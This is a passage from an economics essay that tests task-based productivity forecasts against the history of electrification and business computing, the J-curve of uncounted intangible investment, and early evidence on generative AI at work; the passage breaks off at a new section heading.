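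Damron's comparison of full and partial electrification gives some support to David's argument that old equipment limits the gains from a new technology. Mills that relied entirely on electricity produced about 11 percent more per worker than mills without it. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water produced only about 1 percent more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. But the comparison does not follow the same mills over time, and the fully electric mills were probably newer.

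Damron's 9 percent is more reliable than the 20 to 30 percent in Crocker's summary, and it brings the result much closer to the forecast from 1900. If raw cotton made up half of a mill's costs, a 9 percent rise in output from the same workers, spindles and horsepower would lower the cost of cloth by about 4 percent, compared with the analyst's highest estimate of 3 percent.

However, cotton mills may have gained less than other factories. Damron also matched 1,140 plants in other industries between the reports for 1915 and 1920, and those that electrified raised output per worker by about 25 percent relative to the rest. Both estimates come from before-and-after comparisons, which leave out new factories. New factories could gain more, since established plants often had to fit motors into buildings designed for shafts.

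If the gains were this large, it is puzzling that so many owners waited. Damron finds evidence of three obstacles:

- Existing equipment: mills with water wheels were less likely to switch than mills with steam engines, since water cost very little once the wheel was in place. Most mills that opened after 1915 used electricity from the start.
- Finance: in the other industries, corporations were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity than individual owners. The difference falls to 3 points between firms in the same industry with similar amounts of capital, so having money to invest probably mattered more than legal form.
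- The grid: factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity. Those 30 to 70 kilometres away were no more likely to do so than those farther off.

Of the 136 mills that opened after 1919, 19 did not use electricity. Three of these had bought an old factory, and five were in towns without any electrified mills.

These results support parts of both explanations. The importance of the grid fits Fiszbein and colleagues' argument that access to cheap electricity mattered most, while the importance of old equipment fits David's explanation. In 1929, cotton mills in North Carolina got 77 percent of their power from purchased electricity, compared with 41 percent in Massachusetts, where the industry was older and had more steam engines and water wheels to replace.

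### Electricity in other countries

If electricity raises productivity wherever manufacturers adopt it, the American pattern should appear elsewhere. In *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) looked for it in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. They measured electricity use per manufacturing worker and tested whether its growth was associated with a lasting rise in labour productivity.

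They found no general productivity boost. Gains varied widely between countries and industries, and the strong relationship in the United States did not hold in every other country. Among the 108 British industries they also examined, those that increased their use of electricity between 1930 and 1935 did not consistently raise their productivity more, and the correlation was moderate at best.

Ristuccia and Solomou also dispute David and Wright's claim that Britain had caught up with the United States in using electricity by the end of the 1930s. For most of the period, American workers used about three times as much electricity as European workers. The two claims may be compatible, because David and Wright refer to how widely British factories used electric power, while Ristuccia and Solomou refer to how much electricity each worker used. British manufacturers had good reason to use less,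 since they paid about 50 percent more for electricity than American manufacturers in the mid-1930s.

The American lead also limits how well the comparison can test David's theory. In the mid-1930s, the other four countries used about as much electricity per worker as the United States had in 1920, when the American surge was just starting. If they needed to reach a similar stage first, most of their gains would have come after the data end. Five years during the Depression is also a short time in which to detect the effects of rebuilding factories.

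A weakness of this defence is that anyone can explain a missing gain by saying it has yet to arrive. Ristuccia and Solomou's results are a good reason to doubt that a general-purpose technology must bring a surge in productivity. They also suggest that part of American growth in the 1920s came from conditions that other countries lacked, such as cheap energy and expensive labour.

### Which part of the story survives

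The best-supported part of the usual story is that manufacturers gained more from reorganizing their factories than from saving coal. Devine cites engineers who reported this at the time, and both Damron and Fiszbein et al. find signs of it in independent data. A forecaster who counted only the savings from driving machinery more cheaply would have underestimated the gain. The size of the error is uncertain. The forecast would have been slightly too low for an established cotton mill, but perhaps too low by a factor of ten for manufacturing as a whole.

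The forecast would also have been wrong about the timing. National productivity did not surge until the 1920s. The newer studies don't contradict this, but they weaken the claim that manufacturers needed decades to learn how to use electricity. Where power was cheap, firms changed their equipment and workforce within about ten years. Much of the national delay came from the time it took for the grid to expand and for old factories to wear out.

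An analyst in 1900 could have allowed for some of this by asking where electricity would be cheap and how soon owners would replace their buildings. But even someone who understood unit drive perfectly could not have known about other causes, such as a world war and the end of mass immigration to the United States. David and Wright warn against using the dates of one technology's spread to predict another's, because the path depends on later decisions by firms and governments.

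## Testing the method on business computing

When Paul David compared the dynamo with the computer in 1990, economists were already arguing about why computers seemed to have done so little for growth. Robert Solow had written in a *New York Times* book review in July 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox. Business computing is a better-documented test of the task-based method than electrification, because researchers have followed hundreds of firms over time and asked some of them how they organized their work.

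### Slow growth, a surge and a slowdown

US output per hour grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 but only 1.2 percent a year from 1979 to 1997, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*. Total factor productivity growth fell from 2.2 percent a year to 0.3 percent.

Growth then picked up in the United States but not in Europe. *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) reports that US output per hour grew by 1.3 percent a year from 1980 to 1995 and 2.2 percent from 1995 to 2006, while growth in Europe fell from 2.3 to 1.4 percent. The American surge ended around 2004. Over the next decade productivity grew at half its earlier rate or less, and Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson wrote that the paradox had returned.

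One explanation for the slow years is that firms didn't yet have many computers. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) lists this among the common answers to Solow, based on computers' small share of GDP and of the capital stock. At the large US firms that Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied, computers accounted for about 1 percent of costs in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the stock of computers grew by about 25 percent a year. If a dollar of computers earned the same return as a dollar of other equipment, this would have added 0.01 × 0.25, or 0.25 percentage points, to annual output growth.

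*Beyond Computation* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000) reports that economists using similar methods estimated that computers added about 0.3 percentage points a year to economy-wide growth in the 1970s and 1980s, and 1.0 to 1.1 points in the late 1990s. A contribution of 0.3 points is easy to miss when growth has fallen by more than 2 points for other reasons.

Like a task-based forecast, this calculation leaves out reorganization. It gives the same result whether a firm adds computers without changing how it works or redesigns its work around them.

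### Hospital orders and a factory with black windows

Baxter, which supplied American hospitals, built a computer system to reduce paperwork. A large hospital could generate 50,000 purchase orders a year, and Baxter's sales representatives wrote them out by hand at a cost of $25 to $35 each. Someone scoring tasks would have correctly marked this one as exposed. Brynjolfsson and Hitt put the direct savings at $10 million to $15 million a year, for a system that cost $30 million to build and about $3 million a year to run.

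With the orders on a computer, Baxter could see how much stock each hospital held. It began designing hospitals' stockrooms and refilling them automatically. The hospitals held less stock, ran out less often and no longer had to manage their stockrooms. Baxter's managers believed the extra sales at the 5,500 hospitals using the system were worth more than the savings on paperwork.

Those sales are a poor measure of the gain to the economy, because Baxter presumably took some of them from competitors. But the hospitals' own savings could have been large, since logistics take up as much as 30 percent of a hospital's budget. A forecast based on the time needed to write an order would have left out those savings.

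Buying the technology did not guarantee a gain. A medical products manufacturer that researchers call MacroMed installed computer-controlled machines to make a wider variety of products. It also stopped paying workers by the piece and let them schedule the machines. The results were disappointing at first. One well-meaning worker said the key to productivity was to avoid stopping a machine to change products. That had worked with the old equipment, but it wasted the flexibility of the new machines and filled the factory with half-finished goods.

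MacroMed eventually moved the equipment to a new site with young, handpicked employees who didn't know the old routines. Productivity rose so much that managers had the windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in. A competitor could have bought similar machines but would also have had to work out how to use them.

### What an enterprise system costs

Changes like these are expensive. Enterprise resource planning software connects a company's purchasing, inventory, production, sales and accounts in one system, and according to Hitt, Wu and Zhou (2002), more than 60 percent of multinational firms had installed it. A 1998 survey by the research company Forrester put the average start-up cost of a project at $20.5 million. Computerworld gives the breakdown that Brynjolfsson presented:

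| Item | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Computer hardware | $0.8 million |
| Software | $3.2 million |
| Implementation, including pilots, consultants and process redesign | $9.3 million |
| Deployment, including labour, travel and training | $7.5 million |

Hardware and software made up about a fifth of the cost, and for every dollar of hardware, a firm spent about $21 on implementation and deployment. The items add up to slightly more than the stated total, but the difference barely affects these proportions. The figures leave out the time of existing employees, including top managers, which Brynjolfsson and Hitt say was usually substantial.

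A forecaster who compared the time saved with only the price of the computers and software would have put the cost of a typical project at $4 million instead of about $20 million. Many projects that looked profitable at the lower figure would not have been worth doing, and a firm with good reason to go ahead might have waited until it could afford the remaining $16 million or so.

### Computers and decentralized work

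If reorganization matters, firms that reorganize should get more from their computers. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) tested this in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, using a survey of about 400 large US firms. They asked about practices such as giving line workers broader jobs, letting them make more decisions and organizing them in self-managing teams.

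In the first of two tests, they found that firms with more computers also had more of these practices and more skilled workers, as one would expect if each of the three makes the others more valuable. These firms also screened job applicants more carefully for education and training.

The second test was whether firms with both computers and decentralized work produced more than the separate effects of each would predict. In firms more decentralized than the median, a given percentage increase in computers raised output by 13 percent more than in the median firm. These firms also invested 10 percent more in computers. Firms in the top half for both computers and decentralization were on average 5 percent more productive than firms in the top half for only one.

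AcaWiki's *Beyond the productivity paradox*, a summary of an earlier article by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, describes the 5 percent as an advantage over firms that did neither. It also quotes their warning that a firm can end up worse off if it buys computers without changing how people work. MacroMed's early experience is an example.

The first test cannot rule out that some managers try every new idea, and so would buy computers and set up teams even if neither made the other more useful. The second test partly addresses this, because a taste for novelty would not by itself make the combination more productive. But good managers might choose both and also get more out of everything they buy.

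Two other results show that this is a real problem. Mark Doms, Timothy Dunne and Kenneth Troske found that factories using advanced manufacturing technology were more productive, but had often been more productive before they installed it. In an earlier study, Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that the estimated effect of computers fell by about half when they allowed for permanent differences between firms. They attribute the drop to ways of working that change slowly, but it could also reflect better managers, better locations or loyal customers.

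### Do the returns grow with time?

In *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) controlled for permanent differences between firms by looking at changes within each firm. They followed 527 large US companies from 1987 to 1994 and asked whether those that added more computers had faster productivity growth. They measured the changes over one year and over longer periods of up to seven years.

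Over one year, computers earned about the same return as other investments, but over five to seven years their contribution was up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt conclude that the short-run figure measures the effect of the computers themselves, while the long-run figure also includes the effect of the reorganization firms carry out in later years.

Firms might also buy computers because business is going well. To correct for this, Brynjolfsson and Hitt looked for influences on computer purchases that should not affect productivity directly. For example, a firm whose personal computers were already networked could add more cheaply, while a firm that relied on a mainframe first had to convert its systems. A draft from 2000, covering about 600 firms, gives results with and without this correction. The table shows the estimated rise in output from a 10 percent increase in computers.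 A normal return would be about 0.1 percent.

| Period over which changes are measured | No adjustment | Allowing for industry and year | Correcting for reasons to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.10% | 0.03% | 0.20% |
| 3 years | 0.01% | −0.04% | 0.34% |
| 5 years | 0.24% | 0.18% | 0.19% |
| 7 years | 0.28% | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The first two columns rise over time, apart from a dip at three years. The last column starts high and shows no steady increase. The estimates are imprecise, especially at seven years, where fewer than 500 observations remain, and Brynjolfsson and Hitt acknowledge that the correction is far from ideal. In a version of the analysis that lets firms adjust the size of their workforce, the effect rises at every step, from 0.09 percent over one year to 0.44 percent over seven.

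Measurement error could also make returns seem to grow. Survey counts of a firm's computers contain errors that are large compared with one year's purchases but small compared with seven years' purchases, so one-year comparisons would understate the return. Brynjolfsson and Hitt accept that this could explain the pattern, but point out that the true return would then be as high as the long-run figure. In that case, computers would have had high returns from the start, and the study would no longer be evidence of a delay.

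The return also looks high partly because the calculation compares the extra output only with the cost of the hardware. If a firm spends another $21 on redesign and training for each dollar of hardware, the extra output has to cover that spending too. A return on the computers that is five times the normal rate could then be an ordinary return on the whole project. A forecast that counts only faster tasks can therefore miss much of the extra output and most of the cost of producing it.

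### The same computers under American owners

American companies own many shops, offices and factories in Britain. Bloom and colleagues compared these establishments with others there that could buy the same computers. The American-owned ones should have done better if the American surge came from how American firms manage people, but not if it came from something about the United States, such as its large market.

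The British data cover 1995 to 2003 and contain 21,746 observations from more than 11,000 establishments outside finance. In industries that use computers intensively, such as retail, wholesale and business services, a 10 percent increase in computer capital was associated with about 0.5 percent higher productivity in American-owned establishments and about 0.1 percent in other establishments. In the remaining industries, American-owned establishments had no clear advantage.

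These estimates come from following each establishment over time, so permanent differences between establishments cannot explain the result. To check whether American firms had bought establishments that were about to do well, Bloom and colleagues looked at establishments that changed owners. Before the takeovers, those that American firms later bought got no more from their computers than those that other firms bought. After the takeovers, they got more, but only in the second and third years.

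That timing suggests the new owners needed a year or more to reorganize. But the test is small, with only 261 observations from before the takeovers, and the difference between American and other foreign owners is only marginally significant.

Bloom and colleagues used telephone interviews about management at 720 firms in seven European countries to find out what the American owners did differently. The interviewers scored the managers' answers without telling them. American-owned firms scored higher on people management, meaning hiring, promoting and rewarding good workers and dealing with poor ones. Firms with high scores got more from their computers, regardless of who owned the firm. Once the researchers allowed for this, the American advantage shrank by more than half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Scores for other kinds of management, such as setting targets and running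 the shop floor, made no clear difference to what firms got from computers.

Bloom and colleagues estimate that the stronger effect of computers in American firms could explain about half the gap between US and European productivity growth after 1995. The calculation is rough because it applies an estimate from British establishments to the whole US economy. Comparing these establishments by owner still provides the best evidence that reorganization mattered, because they operated under the same laws and sold in the same markets.

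### Where the surge came from

If computers raised productivity wherever firms used them, productivity should have grown faster in industries that invested heavily in them. *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014) tested this for 387 US manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009, ranking them by the share of investment spent on computers.

Industries one standard deviation higher on this measure increased output per worker by about 10 percent more per decade. But almost all of the difference came from 28 industries that made computers and related electronics. In the other 359, output per worker among the heavy users rose a few percent relative to the rest in the late 1990s, but that advantage was gone by 2009.

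The way output per worker rose is also hard to reconcile with a productivity boom. Firms that can produce more cheaply normally sell more, but in the industries that used computers most, output fell relative to other industries from the 1990s on. Output per worker rose because employment fell even faster. Acemoglu and colleagues also tried a measure based on 17 advanced technologies, including robots and computer-controlled machine tools. Industries that used more of these raised output per worker faster in the 1980s and 1990s, but their relative output also fell, and the productivity gains stopped in the late 1990s.

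These results do not directly contradict the studies of firms. The comparison is between industries, so it misses any gain that all industries shared. It also misses gains that one firm made at the expense of another in the same industry, as Baxter may have done. If much of the benefit Brynjolfsson and Hitt measured came at the expense of competitors, adding up the gains of individual firms would exaggerate the effect on the economy.

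The larger gap is that Acemoglu and colleagues study only manufacturing, while much of the surge came from services. According to Bloom and colleagues, productivity growth rose about as much among Europe's computer makers as among America's. The two regions differed in industries that used computers intensively, mainly wholesale, retail and finance. In light of the later financial crisis, the measured gains in finance may have been partly illusory, but Bloom and colleagues think those in retail and wholesale were real.

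Computers changed what a retailer does. Checkout scanners recorded what customers bought, and suppliers such as Procter & Gamble used the data to restock shelves every day. Supermarkets could keep track of far more products, and manufacturers introduced 16,790 new supermarket products in 1992, up from 1,831 in 1975. Bloom and colleagues also cite research showing that nearly all of the growth in US retail labour productivity came from more efficient stores replacing less efficient ones. Most of the reorganization therefore happened as stores opened and closed, with little change in the average store that stayed open.

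### What a count of tasks in 1985 would have shown

Autor, Levy and Murnane's results suggest that an analyst who listed the tasks of American workers in 1985 and marked the routine ones as suited to computers would mostly have been right. The analyst would have predicted that Baxter could save money on order forms. Weighting the savings by the small amount of computing that firms could afford would then have produced a modest and roughly correct forecast for the next few years.

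Over a longer period, the method would have gone wrong if the analyst had assumed that computers would stay the same. Adjusted for quality, their price fell by about 25 percent a year, so computing that cost $1,000 at the start of a decade cost about $56 at the end. This progress was a large part of the surge. In 1997 businesses and other buyers spent about 1.4 percent of US GDP on computer hardware, so a 25 percent fall in its price was equivalent to a productivity gain of 0.35 percent for the whole economy. Hulten's theorem accounts for this gain well, but only if the forecaster includes the industry that makes the technology. A list of tasks that computers could do for their users leaves that industry out.

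The task count would also have given two establishments with the same jobs the same score, whoever owned them. In Bloom and colleagues' data, computer capital per hour grew by about 22 percent a year in both the United States and Europe. At that rate, in the industries that used computers most, they added about 1.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth in American-owned establishments and about 0.3 points in establishments with other owners. The same forecast might have been about right for Europe but several times too low for the United States.

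For most of American manufacturing, the forecast could have been too high. A factory with many exposed tasks would have had a high score, but outside computer making, Acemoglu and colleagues found no lasting advantage for the heaviest users of computers. In retail, the forecast would have been too low. Looking at cashiers and stock clerks, the analyst might have predicted faster checkouts, but the task lists would have looked much the same in a store about to close and in the one that replaced it.

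None of the scores would have indicated that growth would pick up in 1995 or slow again about a decade later. Knowing about reorganization did not make the timing predictable either. In 2003 the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago pointed out that computers required large investments in learning and reorganization, and that electric power had also taken a long time to raise productivity. It concluded that fairly strong productivity growth could continue for an extended period, but growth began to slow within about two years.

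## Counting investment that national accounts miss

A company that installed an enterprise system in the late 1990s spent about four times as much on redesign, consultants and training as on computers and software. National accounts count the computers and software as investment but treat most of the rest as running costs, even though a redesigned process can last as long as a machine. Economists call lasting assets with no physical form intangible capital. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that because the accounts miss much of this capital, measured productivity is too low while firms are building it and too high when they later draw on it. This J-curve is a measurement error, separate from the real delay in productivity gains while firms reorganize.

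### One firm over ten years

Suppose a travel insurer with 100 employees introduces fixed-sum policies. A few employees stop handling claims and spend their time designing the policies, connecting the airlines' data and retraining colleagues. Statisticians count these hours as an input but don't count the new process as output, so measured productivity falls. Once the process works, it handles claims that would have needed staff. Output then rises, but the process that raised it isn't recorded as an input.

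In the table, one person who spends a year on redesign produces a process that does a fifth of a person's work in every later year. Better software also lets everyone do 1 percent more each year, whether or not the redesign succeeds. True productivity counts the redesign as output and the work done by the new process as an input. The example leaves out buildings and equipment to keep the arithmetic simple.

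| Year | Staff on redesign | True productivity | Measured productivity | Measured, if the redesign fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 101.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 102.0 | 94.7 | 93.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 103.0 | 97.3 | 94.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 104.1 | 104.1 | 99.9 |
| 6 | 0 | 105.1 | 110.1 | 105.1 |
| 7 | 0 | 106.2 | 111.2 | 106.2 |
| 8 | 0 | 107.2 | 112.4 | 107.2 |
| 9 | 0 | 108.3 | 113.5 | 108.3 |
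| 10 | 0 | 109.4 | 114.6 | 109.4 |

By year 3, measured productivity has fallen 5 percent, although true productivity has risen 2 percent. Measured productivity then grows by more than 5 percent a year for three years, and a forecast extrapolated from that growth would be far too high. From year 7, both series grow by 1 percent a year again.

Most of the surge is a return on the earlier work. If the new process goes out of date after year 10, the insurer earns about 9 percent a year on the redesign, a decent return but far lower than the measured growth implies.

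### The formula

For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues add the missing investment to standard growth accounting. In simplified form,

true TFP growth = (1 − η) × *g* + η × (*i* − *k*)

where

- *g* is official TFP growth
- η (eta) is uncounted investment as a share of total output, including that investment
- *i* is the growth rate of uncounted investment
- *k* is the growth rate of the capital stock.

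The formula adds the growth of the missing output and subtracts the growth of the capital that helped produce it. It assumes that uncounted capital grows as fast as the capital in the accounts.

Suppose uncounted investment is 5 percent of output and grows by 15 percent a year, while capital grows by 3 percent and official TFP by 1 percent. True TFP growth is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (15 − 3), or 1.55 percent. If uncounted investment later shrinks by 5 percent a year, the same formula gives 0.55 percent, so the official figure of 1 percent is too high.

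Even a large amount of uncounted investment therefore causes little error if it grows steadily. For example, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that each dollar of research and development (R&D) capital comes with roughly another dollar of uncounted assets, but US firms have expanded R&D at a fairly even pace for decades. Counting those assets lowers the level of TFP in 2017 by only 1.6 percent.

### Estimates for the United States

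Software spending grew much faster. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues include R&D, computer hardware and software, their estimate of US TFP is 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. Software accounts for most of the difference.

| | Official TFP growth per year | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 1.63% | 2.20% |
| 2005–2017 | 0.40% | 0.71% |
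| Slowdown, in percentage points | 1.23 | 1.49 |

The adjustment raises growth in both periods, but by more in the first, so the slowdown after 2004 becomes larger. Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a talk based on the same research, explains that uncounted investment could account for the slowdown only if the error had grown around 2004, but the error was larger before then. Anyone who blames weak growth on the J-curve therefore has to show that the error is growing, which is harder than showing that it exists.

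### What share prices reveal

Since nobody records these assets directly, Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer them from the stock market. If investors value a company at $200 million and its books show assets of $100 million, the other $100 million may be the value of assets the books omit. To find which recorded assets accompany unrecorded ones, they compared the market values of US companies from 1962 to 2017 with what the companies owned. Each dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about $1 of market value, and each dollar of R&D capital with $1.50 to $2.80, depending on the controls. They attribute the excess over $1 to intangible capital.

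They had no such data on companies' computers and software, so they borrowed a figure from a 2002 study, in which each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value. The standard error was $4, so the true figure could plausibly be from $4 to $20. They used $10, which implies that every dollar of hardware or software comes with $9 of assets that the accounts miss.

Most of the 15.9 percent depends on that choice. At $10, software alone raises TFP by 12.4 percent at the start of 2017. At $5, the adjustment would be roughly 6 percent, and at $2 it would be less than 2 percent. The costs of enterprise systems in the 1990s suggest about $5. A figure of $10 would be justified only if the unrecorded time of existing employees had doubled the cost of the whole project.

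Share prices also reflect things other than useful assets. The model assumes perfect competition and investors who are right on average. If a software company's shares are expensive because its customers can't easily leave, the method counts its expected monopoly profits as intangible capital. A stock-market bubble would be worse, because measured intangible capital would peak just before investors realized it was worth little.

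*The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to listed firms in five countries from 2006 to 2020. It found that official figures understated US TFP growth by as much as 1.6 percentage points in 2019, but by much less in France, Germany, Britain and Japan. For software alone, the largest error it found in the US figures was 1.4 points, twice the peak that Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found for the years after 2006.

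In some countries, each dollar invested in software or R&D was associated with less than a dollar of market value, which would suggest that firms had wasted part of the money. Bounfour and colleagues treat these results as anomalies and replace them with the five-country average. They report that setting the values to exactly $1 leads to the same conclusions, but this step still calls for caution because both choices assume that firms wasted none of the money.

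*Unveiling the J-curve* (Bijnens, Konings and Putseys, 2025) measures this investment using Belgian tax records instead of share prices. Belgian firms must report their sales to each business customer, so the records show how much each firm bought from software developers, designers, trainers and consultants. The paper compares firms that suddenly spent far more than usual on these services with firms that did so at least seven years later. Standard measures understated the first group's TFP by about 3 percent over seven years, with the largest errors in small and young firms. The data include firms' own R&D but no other in-house work, so they would leave out the travel insurer's redesign team.

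### Estimates for AI

In national accounts, the data centres and chips that companies buy for AI count as investment. Brookings' *Counting AI* lists other spending that the accounts mostly record as running costs, such as preparing company data, building prompt libraries, testing models and changing routines.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues made only a rough calculation for AI. In 2010–17, US GDP grew 0.55 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2000–07, a difference worth $107 billion in 2017. Companies' recorded investment in AI was $26 billion to $39 billion, so AI could account for the whole shortfall if each dollar came with $2.70 to $4.10 of uncounted investment. They considered this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, and judged the effects small but growing. Even for 2017, the calculation is generous to the AI explanation, because uncounted investment that stays at $107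 billion a year lowers measured growth only in the first year. To keep growth down, it would have to rise by about $107 billion every year.

*Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026) presents a St. Louis Fed model that can be used to estimate the dip in measured TFP that AI might cause. In the model, a new technology permanently raises potential TFP by 1 percent. Firms respond by investing about 7 percent more in intangible capital, and measured TFP at first falls by about 0.4 percent. If the effect scales up evenly, Acemoglu's ten-year gain of 0.66 percent would cause a dip of less than 0.3 percent, too small to distinguish from normal variation in the figures. If the 3.1 percent gain in Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario came all at once, it would cause a dip of about 1.2 percent, roughly the size of a normal year's TFP growth. However,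 the dip follows largely from the model's assumption that firms can barely use the new technology until they have built the intangible capital to go with it.

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, instead use accounts that already treat intangible assets as investment. They estimate that AI could add up to 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe, depending on how far AI outperforms an average technology. They also argue that AI is already visible in US figures, because software and the R&D behind it supplied half of the 2 percent annual productivity growth from 2017 to 2024. But that half includes all software, not just AI, and Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup in productivity mostly predates the spread of generative AI.

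### A temporary dip or a disappointing technology

The main objection to the J-curve is that people can use it to excuse any weak productivity figure. A technology that will soon raise productivity and one that never will can produce similar figures for years. In year 3 of the insurer's project, measured productivity is 94.7 if the redesign will work and 93.8 if it will fail, a gap too small for any manager to tell which case applies. The theory also doesn't specify when productivity should recover, and its supporters can point out that electrification took decades.

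Economists already use the curve to reach opposite conclusions about the same economy. In February 2026, Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that Brynjolfsson believed the United States was moving into the "harvest phase", when earlier investment pays off. Ten months later, Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan wrote that the figures fit the early phase. They cite TFP growth, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, of 1.16 percent a year since 2023, compared with 1.11 percent over the past ten years. Those figures would look much the same if AI had had no effect. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, a Chinese news report, 冯 (2026) quotes the economist Ilian Mihov, who calculates that TFP growth turned negative in 2026 and sees no AI miracle.

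Heavy spending on intangible assets doesn't guarantee a later surge either. Goraya's *The Rise of Intangible Capital and the Macroeconomic Implications* models a shift towards such assets that makes it costlier for firms to adjust their investment and can accompany a decline in aggregate productivity.

Several observations could separate a temporary dip from a disappointment:

| What to observe | Temporary dip | Disappointing technology |
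|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Productivity falls where firms have moved people to redesign and training | Productivity is just as weak where they haven't |
| Order of recovery | Firms that started first recover first | Early starters do no better, or give up |
| After redesign spending slows | Measured productivity rises above its old trend | It returns to the old trend at most |
| Market value | Investors value the firms' AI spending above its cost | They value it below cost |

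The third is the most informative but comes last. At the insurer, measured productivity reaches 110.1 in year 6 if the redesign works and 105.1 if it fails. A partial recovery is weak evidence that the redesign worked, because productivity improves as soon as people go back to their normal jobs. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan also simulate a bubble, in which firms invest because they expect gains that never arrive. When the firms learn this, they cut investment, and output falls below where it would have been without the boom.

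Researchers can check the order of recovery sooner by following firms that adopted AI at different times, as one study of US manufacturers did. Market value is the weakest test because a bubble would also raise it.

Records of staff time would also limit how long forecasters can use the J-curve to explain weak measured growth. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan put US investment in organizational capital and training at about 5 percent of GDP a year. To hide one percentage point of annual growth, uncounted investment has to rise by about 1 percent of GDP every year. If all of that 5 percent went uncounted, it would have to double within five years and triple within ten. Investment on that scale would take millions of people away from their usual work to redesign it, and a forecaster who still blames the J-curve by then should be able to show that this has happened.

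## Checking the forecast against what AI has done so far

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so economists now have about four years of evidence on what generative AI does at work. In experiments, it often speeds up a single task by 10 to 30 percent, but economists can't confidently credit it with much of the growth in national productivity. Firms may still be reorganizing, in which case most of the gain is yet to come, or the final gain may be small. The national average would have barely moved in either case, so researchers have to compare firms that have reorganized more with firms that have reorganized less to tell which explanation is right.

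### From a faster task to a faster worker

Many of the experiments behind today's forecasts are already dated. Both experiments in Acemoglu's calculation tested models from 2022 or earlier. In three trials published in 2024, companies gave a coding assistant to randomly selected software developers. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) reports that the 4,867 developers in these trials finished 26 percent more pieces of work when they had the assistant, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 percent.

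Another trial covered more than 6,000 people at sixty organizations. Those who used Microsoft's Copilot completed documents 12 percent faster and spent less time on email.

More recent field experiments show that AI's effect depends heavily on where a firm uses it. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), one technical team at an online retailer added generative AI to several workflows and tested each addition in a randomized experiment. Most of the additions raised sales in the short term, but by different amounts, probably in part because the AI had less to add in workflows that already used automation or human help. Task scores based on what a model can do would not account for this. The results are also hard to use in a growth forecast, because a retailer's extra sales may replace sales at another shop.

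Alibaba tested an assistant for its customer-service agents that identified the customer's problem and proposed a solution at the start of a chat. According to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), agents replied faster, but the assistant disrupted the work of some top performers. A forecaster who applies the average time saving to every agent would count a gain for those top performers too. Rinehart (2026) warned in testimony to the US Senate that quality can also stagnate or fall when people rely on AI too much or use it for tasks beyond its abilities.

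Even a reliable gain on one task is smaller as a share of the whole working day. If an office worker spends a quarter of the day on documents and AI cuts that time by 12 percent, the worker saves 3 percent of the day.

### Danish pay and working hours

Workers in Denmark reported a similar time saving, 3 percent on average. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked large surveys of chatbot use to government records of pay and working hours. They found no effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 1 percent.

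In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), which covers a longer period than their earlier study, Humlum and Vestergaard report that most employers in exposed occupations have started chatbot initiatives and that workers say they benefit. But they still find no effect on earnings or hours, and can rule out effects larger than 2 percent two years after adoption. The result also holds for early adopters, heavy chatbot users, and workplaces that have invested substantially in AI.

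That last finding is some evidence against the idea that only reorganization is missing, because workplaces that have invested more should be further along. But pay is an indirect measure of productivity. If workers saved 3 percent of their time and received a quarter of the benefit as higher pay, their earnings would rise by 0.75 percent, too little for the study to detect. The employer could keep the rest as profit, or workers could spend the saved time on something that adds little to output.

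Jobs have changed more than pay. Humlum and Vestergaard found that employers had given workers new responsibilities, such as producing content with AI, checking its output and connecting it to other systems. Workers who adopted chatbots were also more likely to move to better-paid occupations, but too few did so to affect average earnings. A task list from 2022 would include few of the new responsibilities, some of which presumably take up part of the time AI saves.

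A rough calculation shows what a 3 percent saving might mean for a whole economy. TechInformed, reporting on a Federal Reserve staff note, says that about 41 percent of US workers used generative AI for work in November 2025. If each of them saved 3 percent of their time and turned all of it into output, Hulten's theorem would give

0.41 × 0.03 × 0.6 ≈ 0.007

where 0.6 is labour's share of income. TFP would be 0.7 percent higher after three years, which is about what Acemoglu forecast for ten.

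The 0.7 percent estimate is probably too high, because the Danish workers were in exposed occupations, many Americans who use AI at work do so only occasionally, and nobody turns every saved minute into output. But even 0.7 percent over three years is less than 0.25 percentage points a year, which economists could easily miss in national figures. The lack of a visible national effect is therefore weak evidence against a gain of this size. It would be much stronger evidence against the 1.8 points a year in Anthropic's forecast if anyone had expected that gain to start immediately.

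### What executives report

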